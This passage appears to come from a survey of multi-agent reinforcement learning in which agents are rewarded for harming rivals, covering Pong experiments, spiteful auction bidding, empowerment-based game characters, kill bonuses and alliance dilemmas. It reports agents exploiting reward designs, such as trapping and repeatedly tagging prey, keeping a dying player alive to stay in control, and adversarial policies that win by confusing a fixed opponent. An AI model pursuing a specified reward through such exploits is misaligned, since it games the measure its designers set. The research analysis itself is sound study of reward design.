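A dose-response experiment would measure how behaviour changes as the harm weight increases in steps. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues came close to this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), using the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A separate deep Q-learning agent controlled each paddle, using a neural network to estimate Q-values from the screen image.

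An agent that missed the ball always received −1. The agent that had put the ball past it received ρ, and the researchers tried nine values of ρ from −1 to +1. If we count only the −1 for missing as the game reward, ρ is the harm weight λ, because an agent gains ρ for each point the other loses. At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong. At ρ = 0 an agent's reward depends only on its own misses, and at ρ = −1 both agents receive −1 whenever either one misses.

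The agents trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps each, or 12.5 million steps. Tampuu and colleagues then had them play ten test games and measured how often the paddles hit the ball per point, how often the ball bounced off a wall between paddle hits, and how long the agent that had just scored took to serve again:

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Serving time (frames) |
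|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The clearest effect of a positive ρ, which rewards an agent when the other misses, is that the agent serves sooner. An agent that never chooses to serve still restarts the game through occasional random actions, after a little over 400 frames on average. Agents with ρ at or below 0 took about that long or longer, so they had learned not to start a new point. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the serving time fell at every step.

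Paddle hits followed a different pattern. They hardly changed between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, fell by about a third at 0.25, and then rose again as ρ became negative. Paddle hits alone are a poor measure of hostility, because a rally can last either when both agents defend well or when neither gains from the other missing. Rallies were almost equally long at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, but the agents at 0.5 served three times as fast and bounced the ball off the walls more often.

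The agents at ρ = 0 returned fewer balls than the competitive ones, even though their only aim was not to miss. They may have had less practice, because they waited so long to serve that they would have played fewer points in the same number of training steps.

The largest change came between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75. At the two lowest values of ρ, the agents sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally between them, apparently without end. Other rallies ended normally, so the number of hits varied widely (409.5 ± 535 at ρ = −0.75).

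The change in serving may happen at the wrong value of ρ. Two equally good players each win half the points, so at ρ = 0.5 each receives an average reward of −0.25 per point. An agent should want to serve at that value only if it expects to win more than two-thirds of the points. Both agents can't be right to expect that, yet both served quickly. Tampuu and colleagues found that their agents overestimated their future rewards, a known bias of Q-learning. In zero-sum Pong, where equally good players should expect about 0, both agents usually predicted about 0.5. The researchers suggest that better estimates might have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ.

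The spread across the ten test games also does not show how much the results would vary if the agents were trained again, so the jump in wall bounces at ρ = 0.25 may be a real effect or chance variation in training. In Pong, an agent can score only by making the other miss, so the experiment cannot test whether a harm term would lead agents to abandon a peaceful, profitable activity, as the Stag Hunt calculation predicts.

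### Social value orientation

Games in which agents can prosper together are the subject of research on social value orientation, the psychological scale that describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training reward:

u_i = r_i − w · |θ_SVO − θ(R)|

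Here θ(R) is the reward angle, which describes how reward is currently divided. It is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. The angle is 45° if everyone earns the same positive amount and 0° if only the agent earns anything. θ_SVO is the angle the agent is trained to prefer, and w determines how much it loses by deviating from that angle.

Using a target angle differs from subtracting λ·r_j in two ways. First, the angle depends only on the relative sizes of the rewards, so an agent with a target of 0° receives the same penalty whether everyone earns 1 or 10. Second, a linear harm term rewards an agent for each further point that others lose, however badly off they already are, whereas an agent that has reached its target angle has no reason to make others lose more.

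McKee and colleagues used only targets from 0° to 90°, so they tested no competitive or spiteful orientations, although they do describe a competitive player who wants to maximise the difference between the two payoffs, which corresponds to λ = 1. They call agents with a target of 0° individualistic and compare them to selfish agents, but these agents' reward contains a small harm term, because the formula penalises them whenever others earn something. Suppose that the agent and the others each earn 1. With the angle in radians and w = 0.2, the value used in one of the two games, the agent's penalty is 0.16. If the others' average falls to 0, the penalty disappears. An agent indifferent to others would need w = 0, whatever its target.

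The harm term probably had little effect in these games. The most powerful weapon was a beam that took 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the agent it hit. Firing it would push the others' average far below zero and the angle well past its target. Populations with a target angle of 0° fired the beam often at first but quickly learned to stop.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler formula:

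u_i = r_i · cos θ + (the others' average reward) · sin θ

The angle θ is another way to write a linear weight. Dividing the reward by cos θ does not change which policy is best, so for angles between −90° and 0° the harm weight λ is −tan θ. At −45°, λ is 1, and close to −90° the agent gives almost no weight to its own reward.

The study trained a competitive agent at only one angle, −15°, which gives a λ of about 0.27. It learned alongside a selfish agent (0°) and two prosocial ones (60° and 75°). The agents played Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma in a grid world, where they collected "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and received payoffs that depended on both players' mixes of tokens. Behaviour became more altruistic as the angle increased.

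A λ of 0.27 would just exceed the threshold of 1/4 in the matrices above, but Madhushani and colleagues used different payoffs. In their Chicken, a player that refuses to yield to a defector gives up 2 points to take 5 from it, so the threshold is 0.4. In their Stag Hunt, a player that defects against a cooperator gives up 2 points to take 4 from it, so the threshold is 0.5. To cross these thresholds, the researchers would have needed angles below about −22° in Chicken and −27° in Stag Hunt. A harm term could also do little to worsen the outcome in their Stag Hunt, because a comparison group of purely selfish agents already learned to defect.

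The study does support the prediction about Chicken when only one player is aggressive. Madhushani and colleagues trained a new, selfish agent against agents that had already been trained. It learned to cooperate with opponents that mostly defected and to defect against those that mostly cooperated, so the aggressive opponents got the larger payoff.

A fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, let players harm each other directly. Five players eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives the eater 1 point. An orange one takes 0.1 points from the eater, freezes it for 15 steps and destroys each red mushroom with 25% probability. Madhushani and colleagues call the orange mushroom spiteful and report that agents with low or negative angles ate it.

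The harm term probably does not explain this behaviour. If the five players would otherwise have shared the red mushrooms equally, an agent that destroys them loses as much as the average rival does. At λ = 0.27, the harm term makes up for only about a quarter of that loss, and the agent also loses the 0.1 for eating an orange mushroom. An agent that expected to get few of the red mushrooms might still gain from destroying them, but agents may also have eaten the orange ones by mistake. The finding covers low angles as well as negative ones, so it is not specific to the competitive agent.

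A single negative angle gives little evidence about what happens as λ grows, and this one is below the threshold in both games that have a threshold. More recent work may not fill this gap. None of the social terms in Mohamed and colleagues' 2026 paper is a constant negative weight on the others' reward.

### Bidding to make a rival pay

Economists and computer scientists have worked out the effect of a harm weight in much more detail for auctions. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) studies bidders who want both to profit and to see their competitors lose. These results describe equilibria, in which no bidder can do better by changing its strategy alone, and they involve no learning. They show what a harm weight does when an agent's only action is to name a price.

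*Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) writes out the utility of such a bidder. With s for the degree of spite, it is

u_i = (1 − s) · (own profit) − s · (sum of the others' profits)

At s = 0 the bidder is selfish, and at s = 1 it aims only to reduce others' profits. With two bidders, the harm weight λ is s/(1 − s), so s = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1.

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Chen and Kempe (2012), in *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, restate the equilibrium bids that Brandt and colleagues found. If there are n bidders, and each bidder's value v for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they are:

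- First-price auction: v · (n − 1)/(n − s)
- Second-price auction: (v + s)/(1 + s)

A selfish bidder in a first-price auction bids less than the item is worth to it, because bidding the full value would leave no profit if it won. As s rises, it bids closer to its true value. A rival's win at a low price now reduces the bidder's reward, so it accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of preventing that win.

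In a second-price auction, a selfish bidder can do no better than bid its true value. A spiteful bidder bids more because, if it loses with the second-highest bid, its bid sets the price, and a higher bid takes more money from the winner at no cost to the loser. The risk is that it wins and pays more than the item is worth to it. At s = 0.25, for example, a bidder with a value of 0.60 bids 0.68. If its only rival has a value of 0.58 and bids 0.664, the first bidder wins, pays 0.664 and loses 0.064.

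With two bidders, these formulas give the following average revenue for the seller:

| Spite (s) | Harm weight (λ) | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 | No interest in own profit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This agrees with Brandt and colleagues' general result that the second-price auction brings in more money unless the bidders are entirely selfish or entirely malicious.

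Spite in these auctions shifts value from the bidders to the seller without destroying any. The bidder who values the item most still wins it, and that value averages 0.67. When both bidders are selfish, they keep half of this as profit. At s = 0.5 in the second-price auction, they keep only 0.11, and the seller gets the rest. In Chicken, by contrast, two players with a harm term destroy value they could have shared.

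A bidder can put a negative weight on rivals' profits without wanting those rivals to suffer. Brandt and colleagues also have in mind closed markets, where a competitor's loss today probably means more profit for the bidder later. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, which extends the analysis to bidders with different degrees of spite, mentions both long-term advantage and psychological motives. When the motive is future profit, the bidder's aggression is a means to that profit, and s stands in for gains that the model leaves out.

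Even a tiny harm weight can change behaviour if agents can harm others without hurting themselves. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) considers bidders who put their own profit first and harm others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. It calls an auction robust to them if, when everyone bids truthfully, nobody can lower another's profit without lowering their own. The second-price auction is not robust in this sense. Suppose two bidders value an item at 0.90 and 0.60 and both bid truthfully. The first wins with a profit of 0.30. If the second had bid 0.89 instead, its own profit would still have been zero, but the winner's would have fallen to 0.01.

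## What do agents do when they are rewarded for disabling or draining an opponent?

When an agent's reward subtracts a rival's score, the agent has to work out how to lower that score. A designer can instead reward a particular kind of damage, such as lost health, a kill or reduced freedom to act. The agent then maximises that damage, which is not always the same as winning the game.

### Taking away a player's options

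The game character that Guckelsberger and colleagues built tries to reduce the player's empowerment, the measure of influence introduced earlier. Formally, n-step empowerment is

max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent perceives n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the action sequences. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same perception, or if what the agent perceives is random whatever it does.

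A player that can stay put or step onto any of four neighbouring squares has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Wounds make actions fail, so at half health a step works only half the time and the player's empowerment falls to 1 bit. At a quarter of its health, it falls to 0.5 bits.

On each turn, the character chooses its action in three stages:

1. For each action it could take, it predicts the state of the game immediately afterwards. It calculates the player's empowerment there, because the player moves next.
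2. It predicts the player's reply, treating all the player's actions as equally likely. In the resulting states it calculates its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment, which is the influence of its own actions on what the player perceives.
3. It adds up its own, the player's and the transfer empowerment with the weights given earlier (0.5, −0.5 and 0.1), and takes the action with the highest total.

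Each empowerment calculation looks three steps ahead, and the character plans without learning. In this qualitative study, Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the level or the characters' abilities and described what happened.

In the first experiment, a wall divided the arena and the character could shoot. With the default weights, it stayed in its own half and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. When the researchers lowered the weight on the character's own empowerment to 0.1 and set the weight on the player's empowerment to −1, it chased the player instead. When the player could shoot too, the character dodged and kept its distance.

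In the second experiment, the character and the player stood on a platform surrounded by lava. A character that could only move closed in on the player and blocked its way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. A character that could fly and shoot retreated over the lava from a player armed only for close combat, then returned to attack from a distance. When there was a tile that restored health, a badly hurt character took it, pushing the player off if necessary.

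The third experiment put the character behind a wall, next to switches that fired three turrets along the player's route. It stepped on each turret's switch as the player passed that turret, and between turrets it waited where it could reach the next switch quickest. When the player came near the goal, the character left the switches and attacked directly. When it had less health, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

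The strangest result came from giving the character on the lava platform the power to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was about to die, the character healed it just enough to keep it alive. The player never had enough health to get back to the platform.

Killing the player would have reduced the player's empowerment to zero, which the character's formula rewards. But the character can push and heal a living player, so the player's death also costs it some influence. Let p, a and t be the amounts by which the player's death would lower the player's empowerment, the character's own and the transfer empowerment. The character does better to keep the player alive if

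0.5a + 0.1t > 0.5p

A dying player has little empowerment left to lose, so p is small and even a modest value of a is enough. Consistent with this, the character let the player die when Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment.

The character assumes that the player acts at random, which makes some of its predictions poor. When it flies out over the lava, for example, it predicts that the player is as likely to follow as to stay on the platform. The researchers suggest modelling the player as someone who tries to increase their own empowerment. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of steps the character looks ahead, so a longer lookahead would need approximations.

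### Armies and hunters

In *MAgent*'s Battle, a hit earns 0.2 and a kill earns 5. *MAgent* reports that after self-play, armies of hundreds of agents encircled their enemies and used guerrilla tactics. *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, which demonstrates the Abmarl simulation tool, describes hunters rewarded for killing foragers. The hunters chased foragers, split up groups and trapped stragglers against the edge of the map. The foragers, rewarded for collecting resources, learned to scatter when a hunter approached. Neither source counts how often these tactics occurred, so we can't tell how reliably agents learn them.

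*MAgent*'s Gathering (a different game from DeepMind's) is another case of instrumental aggression. Agents rushed to the food at first, but when two came close they tried to kill each other. In the current version, the Farama Foundation's *Gather*, agents earn their reward by eating. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related task, jungle, in which agents receive more reward for attacking one another than for eating, so they have a reason to attack even when food is plentiful.

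In Battle, the bonuses agents train on do not always match how researchers decide who wins. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains armies on the default rewards but tests them on whether they destroy all their opponents. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) gives 200 for a kill in a similar game, a thousand times its reward for a hit, but awards victory to the team with the most survivors and uses total reward only to break ties.

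When two agents kill each other under the default rewards, each gains 5 for the kill and loses 0.1 for dying, even though neither army gains a numerical advantage. An agent that dies early loses the chance to make more kills, so a one-for-one trade is most attractive near the end of a game.

### Fighting to survive

Neural MMO is a platform for populations of agents that search for food and water and can fight each other. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which an agent earned 1 for every step it stayed alive and nothing for harming others. Attacking was still useful because each point of damage drained one unit of food and one of water from the victim and gave them to the attacker. The strongest attack did 10 damage, which was enough to kill a healthy agent and could supply the attacker for ten steps. A forest tile gave only 5 units of food.

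Agents learned to keep their distance and strike when a target came just within range. The environment directed each attack at the agent with the lowest health, so agents learned when and how to attack, but not whom to target. The designers also made new agents immune for their first 15 steps so that attackers couldn't kill them as soon as they appeared.

In a later version, agents received −1 for dying and nothing otherwise. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, compared a fighting population with one that only foraged:

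| Map | Population | Steps alive | Kills per agent | Achievement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Foraging | 132 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Small | Fighting | 52 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Large | Foraging | 356 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Large | Fighting | 57 | 0.96 | 2.34 |

Each population played among copies of itself. The fighters died much sooner on both map sizes, but on small maps they scored higher on achievements, which are milestones such as defeating three other players.

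*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on the platform that did reward kills. Sixteen teams of eight agents earned 0.5 points for each final blow on an opponent, plus points for survival. The last surviving team received 10 points and the next received 6. Surviving longest instead of second-longest therefore added four points, the same as killing all eight agents on an opposing team.

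Most entrants avoided fighting, but realikun, the entry that won every track, sought it out. Liu and colleagues suggest that aggressive agents grew stronger than cautious ones, which gave them an advantage later in the game, when fighting became unavoidable. However, passerby, another top-three entry that was also aggressive, scored more combat points than the cautious doublez but took more damage and survived less well.

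The kill bonus of 0.5 was part of the contest score, but entrants could train their agents on other rewards or write the rules by hand, so the contest does not show that the bonus taught agents to fight. The organisers' practice opponents are more direct evidence of the effect of training rewards. The organisers first rewarded basic skills, including attacking, which produced agents they called "reckless". Further training with added penalties turned these into "cowards" that never attacked a stronger rival first. The next version, *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), scores agents by the tasks they complete.

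### A large bonus and few kills

Even a large kill bonus may produce little fighting. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained two agents in a room where they could attack each other, collect healing items and try to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. In the most competitive version, an agent earned 1 for each step it stayed alive and 100 for a kill, and lost 100 for dying. After 10 million steps of training, the number of kills per episode was still close to zero, although it was slowly rising.

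Agents killed more often in a version with no kill bonus, where the episode continued until both were dead. In two other versions without a bonus, the episode ended when only one agent remained, and the agents learned to stop attacking each other. Fanti's explanation is that killing the opponent in these versions also ends the reward for staying alive, which may be worth more than the kill.

This cannot fully explain the result, because Fanti used a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, even one point per step forever has a discounted value of only 100, so an agent certain of a kill would do at least as well by taking it. The danger of dying probably matters more. In an even fight, the possible gain and loss of 100 cancel out, and an agent that fights early also gives up the points it could have earned by staying alive. The agents may also have been undertrained, since they sometimes wandered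 out of the safe zone by accident.

Changing other rewards can also reduce fighting. In Erickson (2026), *Shaping Emergent Competitive and Cooperative Behaviors in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, teams could fight each other or mine asteroids. Teams fought less when Erickson raised either the penalty for dying or the reward for mining, but neither change eliminated fighting.

### When a living victim is worth more

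When agents are rewarded for each hit, killing a victim ends the rewards they can get from it. In *MAgent*'s Pursuit game, predators earned a reward each time they attacked prey, and they learned to surround and trap a prey animal with their teammates so that they could collect a reward on every step afterwards.

In the current version of the Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit*, a predator receives 1 for tagging a prey and loses 0.2 for each attempt, so a successful tag should bring it 0.8. Tags do no damage, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. A predator that trapped a prey after 100 steps and tagged it on every later step would earn 320. The designers expected this behaviour and wrote that predators are encouraged to trap prey so that they can tag them continually. It would be a failure only if they had wanted the predators to move on or finish the prey off. The Foundation's *Simple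 Tag* has a similar rule, under which pursuers receive 10 for each collision and their target loses 10.

The large kill bonus in Battle discourages this kind of farming. In the current version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, an agent has 10 health, loses 2 when hit and regains 0.1 per turn. A hit earns 0.2, but every attack carries a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker gains 0.1. A hypothetical attacker that has trapped an enemy with almost no health left could kill it now for 5, or wait 20 turns until it can survive another hit. The extra hit would earn 0.1, but at a discount factor of 0.99, the delay would reduce the value of the eventual kill by about 0.9. Even 50 such hits over a full game of 1,000 turns would earn only 5, as much as killing the enemy once.

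Without a kill bonus, the last hit would earn no more than any other, and it would end the reward available from that enemy. The attacker would do better to leave the enemy barely alive, hit others while it recovered, and then return to it.

Limiting how often an agent can collect a bonus is another way to prevent farming. In the achievement system of Suarez and colleagues, an agent can complete each task only once per episode, so a second set of three kills earns no further bonus. The limit also removes the direct reward for any further kills the designer might have wanted.

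When only the final blow earns a reward, an agent can let others wear an opponent down and then take the kill. The scoring in the 2022 contest allowed this, and it gave teams attacking the same opponent a reason to compete for the last hit.

### Winning by making the opponent malfunction

Rewarding only the final result avoids the problem of farming hits, but it does not ensure that the winner plays well. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this in contests between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against a runner that no longer learned. The game was zero-sum, and at the end of each episode the blocker received a reward if the runner failed and a penalty if the runner crossed the line.

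The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner failed in 86% of episodes. Against a normal blocker, which had trained against runners that were also learning, the runner failed in only 47%.

To find out whether the blocker was physically getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner:

| Opponent | Runner wins when it can see the opponent | Runner wins when it cannot |
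|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 53% | 22% |
| New blocker | 14% | 99% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the new one. The new blocker was therefore winning because its posture affected the runner's decisions. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so not just any strange behaviour would have worked.

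The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses as soon as it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one of its three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than the normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also trained a victim further against its adversary. This protected the victim from that adversary, but they could then find a new one that beat it. The new adversary relied more on physical interference, so repeating this training might gradually leave fewer weaknesses to exploit.

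The victims had also trained mainly on a reward for winning, with some additional guidance at the start, and had learned to run, kick and block. The adversary, however, trained against a fixed opponent, so it needed to find only one weakness, which the opponent could not learn to correct. A high win rate against a single fixed opponent is therefore weak evidence that an agent would do well against others.

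### One captive, five rewards

To compare these harm terms, suppose that an attacker has trapped an opponent that is close to death. Leaving aside the attacker's other rewards, its best action depends on what the harm term measures:

| What the harm term measures | What the attacker should do | What it can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's score | Keep the opponent from scoring, or make it lose points repeatedly | Any way of lowering the score, including ones the designer did not foresee |
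| Hits | Hit it as often as possible without killing it | A victim that recovers or takes no damage |
| Kills | Kill it at once | Damage done by others, or trades of one life for another |
| The opponent's empowerment | Kill it, or keep it powerless if a living victim gives the attacker more influence | Restrictions that leave the opponent's score or health unchanged |
| Defeat | Do whatever ends the game in its favour | Flaws in the particular opponent |

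The first row shows that farming does not require a hit bonus. Suppose the designer of a two-player version of Adversarial Pursuit removes the predator's reward for tagging but subtracts λ times the prey's score from the predator's total. The prey still loses 1 each time it is tagged, and the predator still loses 0.2 per attempt. By the earlier formula for a single attack, tagging increases the predator's total whenever λ is above 0.2, so the predator again has a reason to trap its prey and tag it on every step.

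## When do agents that gain from others' losses join forces against a third?

When there are only two agents, the one that gives up reward to attack is also the only one that gains from the attack. When three agents each gain from the others' losses, an attack on one rewards both of the others, even if only one of them attacked. Two agents can therefore gain from attacking a third together even when neither would attack alone, but each gains more if the other does the attacking. In experiments, learning agents have mostly joined forces only when something made a partner dependable, such as a contract or training with shared rewards.

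### Why two-player results do not carry over

Suppose that three agents each subtract λ times the average reward of the other two. An attack costs the attacker c and the victim d, and nobody keeps any loot. The training rewards then change as follows:

- Attacker: −c + λ·d/2
- Bystander: λ·(c + d)/2
- Victim: −d + λ·c/2

Averaging over the other two agents halves what the attacker gains from the victim's loss. The bystander gains from both the victim's loss and the attacker's. With λ = 1, c = 3 and d = 4, the attacker's training reward changes by −3 + 2 = −1, the bystander's by +3.5 and the victim's by −2.5.

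At these values no agent attacks alone. But if two of them take turns attacking the third, each loses 1 in one round and gains 3.5 in the other, for a total of 2.5 over two rounds. In general, a lone attack pays when c is below λd/2, and taking turns pays when c is below λd/(1 − λ/2). For a victim that loses 4, the limits on c are:

| Harm weight (λ) | Attack on a single opponent | Lone attack among three agents | Two allies taking turns |
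|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The alliance dilemma occurs in the gap between the last two columns, where both allies gain from an attack on the third agent but each prefers the other to carry it out. In the example, an agent whose partner attacks gets 3.5 by waiting and 2.5 by attacking too. If the partner waits, the agent gets 0 by waiting and −1 by attacking. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which attacking the third agent is the cooperative move.

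The limit for two allies is even higher than that for an attack on a single opponent, because each ally's harm term also counts its partner's losses. Suppose λ = 1, c = 6, and each ally attacks once. Both allies lose 6 points and the victim loses 8, yet each ally's training reward rises by 1 because the other two agents lose an average of 7 points.

The gap between the cost limits for lone and joint attacks widens in larger groups. With five agents, λ = 1 and d = 4, a lone attack benefits the attacker only if it costs less than 1. If four agents each attack the fifth once, all four gain as long as each attack costs less than 16.

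Most of the learners described so far were patient enough to take turns attacking, but discovering this arrangement is harder. An agent that takes its turn gives up 1 now for 3.5 in the next round, which is worthwhile at any discount factor above 2/7 (about 0.29), provided its partner would otherwise stop attacking. Most of the learners had discount factors near 0.99. However, an agent that tries a single attack loses 1 in reward, and it has no reason to try again unless its partner responds.

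### Alliance dilemmas among learning agents

A harm weight of 1 makes a three-player game zero-sum, as it does a two-player one. Most research on zero-sum games has used two agents (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*), so there was no third agent to ally against. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studied three-player games. It added no harm term because the scoring already made one player's gain the others' loss. Subtracting the others' average reward would only have rescaled each agent's own.

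They first measured how common alliance dilemmas are. They generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. In each game, they fixed one "stubborn" player's probability of choosing each action, then checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma, repeating this for 11 probabilities. In 54% of the games, at least one probability produced a dilemma. In 12% of those games, the dilemma was strict, meaning that mutual cooperation also beat taking turns at exploiting each other. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

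Two simple games show why learners fail. In Matching, a player whose action differs from both others' gets nothing, and the other two share a payoff of 1. If all three match, each gets 1/3. Suppose the stubborn player always chooses action 0. The other two could both choose 1 and get 1/2 each. But if an agent's partner chooses 1 with probability x, the agent's expected payoffs are:

- Choosing 1: x/2
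- Choosing 0: x/2 + (1 − x)/3

Choosing 0 is better unless the partner is certain to choose 1. Hughes and colleagues found that two agents trained with policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, learned to copy the stubborn player from every starting point except the ideal one.

In Odd One Out, a player whose action differs from both others' takes the whole payoff. Each learner therefore had an incentive to differ from the stubborn player. Both learned to always do so, which made the stubborn player the odd one out, and the learners earned nothing. They could have earned 3/8 each by matching the stubborn player three-quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns as the odd one out.

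The researchers also built a longer game, Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips gets a reward of 1, and players who tie for the lead split it. If everybody discards, each player gets 1/3. If two players exchange all their chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

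A player loses the chip whether it gives it away or discards it, so giving is risky only because the players are rivals. If one partner gives five chips and the other gives four and discards the last, the second partner wins 5–4 and takes the whole payoff. The desire to beat others thus gives two agents reason both to ally and to distrust each other.

On average over ten training runs, three independent learners soon stopped giving chips and settled for a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a program that copied one of the remaining learners. That learner began to give chips to the program, and the two drew while the third player lost. So the learners did not become reliable partners for one another, even though one of them could benefit from having such a partner.

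### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues next let agents sign contracts. On each step, an agent could name a partner, the action it wanted and the action it promised in return. If two agents proposed the same deal, the environment forced both to carry it out. Two agents with this ability learned to exchange chips and shut out a third agent that lacked it. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the pair. During training, their rewards fluctuated, discards fell and the number of contracts rose. Over 50 test games, agents that signed more contracts generally collected more chips.

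In a softer version, contracts were not binding, but agents lost 1 point if they failed to keep a promise within six steps. Agents would have learned to avoid these contracts, because early in training they act almost at random and often break their promises. To prevent this, the researchers made agents propose randomly chosen contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed deals to discard, then discovered deals to exchange gifts, and eventually formed two-player alliances. They gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, probably because they still broke some promises.

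Hughes and colleagues compare the resulting flow of chips to economic growth. The comparison makes the contracts look more beneficial than they are. The total payoff in Gifting is always 1, so whatever the two allies gain comes from the player they exclude.

Some alliances need less trust because helping a partner immediately benefits the helper. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example from General Lotto games, in which players divide limited resources among contests. Two players fight separate contests against a common adversary, which must divide its forces between them. One player can gain by giving some of its budget to the other, because the adversary may then move forces away from the donor and toward the recipient. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) proves that in almost all such games, some alliance raises the two players' combined payoff. The donor can still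 end up worse off, in which case it needs something in return. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, show that transfers benefiting both players can exist even when the players are very uncertain about the adversary's budget or each other's. These mathematical results describe what players could gain, but they do not show that learning agents would find the transfers.

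### Practising on uncertain friends

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to produce dependable partners without contracts. Every training episode began with the agents divided into random groups. Each agent's training reward was a weighted sum of the game rewards in its group, with random weights between 0 and 1, scaled to add up to 1. For example, an agent might receive 0.7 of its own reward and 0.3 of another's.

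Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differed between agents. An agent therefore often had to judge from another's behavior whether it was a friend. In testing, Baker removed the mixing and the noise, so each agent played only for its own reward.

The reported experiments used no negative weights, so no agent was rewarded for another's losses. Baker adds in the closing remarks that negative weights made reputations emerge much more stably in later trials. The paper gives no data for this, but it is plausible, because an agent that may meet real enemies has more reason to remember who behaved badly.

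Ordinary self-interested learners always defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained with the random weights learned to cooperate with one another and defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Two allies taking turns would need this conditional behaviour. Cooperation depended on agents having different information, and they converged on defection when they all saw the same noisy weights.

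Agents also learned to use reputations. In one test, an agent watched two others play and joined only at the last step. It usually defected against a player it had seen defect and cooperated with one it had seen cooperate. A harder experiment tested whether an agent would favour a former partner over a known defector. In some training runs it did so up to 60% more often, but only if the agents had often trained against earlier versions of themselves.

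To study alliances, Baker used a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy. On each round, an agent chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. An agent can therefore gain by betraying its partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she gets 2 from the new partnership and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, for a total of 3 instead of the 2 she would get by staying. Self-interested learners formed no teams and earned about 0. Agents trained with the random weights formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

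Baker's game Oasis comes closer to an attack on a third party. Three agents each start with 20 health and lose 1 per step. They share a food source that supplies 2.1 to 2.7 health per step, enough for two of them. An attack takes 5 health from its target. Agents get a reward of 1 for each step they are alive and a penalty of 100 when they die, then sit out for 100 steps. They get no reward for hurting others, so any aggression is instrumental.

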